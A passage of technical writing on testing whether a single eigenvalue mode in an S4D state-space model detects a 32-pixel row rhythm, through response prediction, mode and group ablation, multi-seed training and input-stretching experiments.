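The sceptics are more convincing about deep networks trained on images or text, where it is safer to interpret groups of overlapping modes or whole kernels. It is reasonable to interpret a single mode if it overlaps little with the others, has a large residue and sits in the first recurrent layer. Researchers can check these conditions from the weights in minutes, before interpreting the mode.

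### Testing a claim about one mode

Four tests could disprove the claim that a first-layer mode with λ = 0.99·exp(2πi/32) detects patterns that repeat every 32 pixels, the width of an image row.

**Predicting the response.** We can calculate from the eigenvalue that the mode's response to sine waves should peak at a period of 32 steps and fall to half power at periods of about 30.4 and 33.7. These values follow from the mode's time course, so a mismatch would only reveal an error in the code. A prediction about real images is more informative. The mode should have more energy on images with strong vertical continuity than on the same images with each row shifted by a random amount, and this difference should be smaller for modes with neighbouring frequencies. Shikder and colleagues similarly compared a mode's energy between classes of signals.

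**Remove the mode alone, then with its near neighbours.** The neighbours are the modes that overlap with it by more than, say, 0.1. The two results have to be read together:

| Removing the mode alone | Removing the group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The mode matters, alone or as part of the group |
| Harmful | Harmless | The modes mostly cancelled |
| Harmless | Harmful | The neighbours can replace the mode |
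| Harmless | Harmless | The network doesn't need the group |

In the pair with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.91, removing one mode raises the kernel's energy from 0.03 to more than 5, while removing both hardly changes the kernel. An experiment that removed only one would make a nearly useless pair look essential. The experiment also needs a control that removes random groups with the same number of modes and similar energy. Pruning studies have removed many modes at once to save computation, but they chose the modes by score rather than by overlap.

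One test is to train the model with several seeds, which set the random starting weights and the order of the training data. If fitting the data requires a 32-step mode, it should appear in most runs, with a similar residue. But chance matches are common. With 384 modes placed uniformly at random on the circle, a second run has about a 70% chance of containing a mode within 0.01 radians of any given angle. In S4D-Lin, matches are weak evidence unless the runs start from different frequencies. Rickenbach and colleagues used four seeds, and Cai and colleagues used three kinds of starting matrix, but both compared whole distributions of eigenvalues rather than individual modes.

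**One test is to change the timescale of the input.** Stretching every image to twice its width changes the period of the row rhythm from 32 steps to 64. In the trained network, the mode's response to that rhythm should fall to about 10% of its former level. In S4D with the zero-order hold, halving Δ should restore the response, apart from a change in overall strength. A network trained from scratch on the stretched images should develop a mode with a period of 64 steps. If it has the same 32-step mode instead, the period probably came from the initialisation. Solozabal and colleagues did something close to this test with whole kernels and found that the peaks matched the row width on both CIFAR-10 and Path-X. Their result doesn't show whether any single mode would pass.
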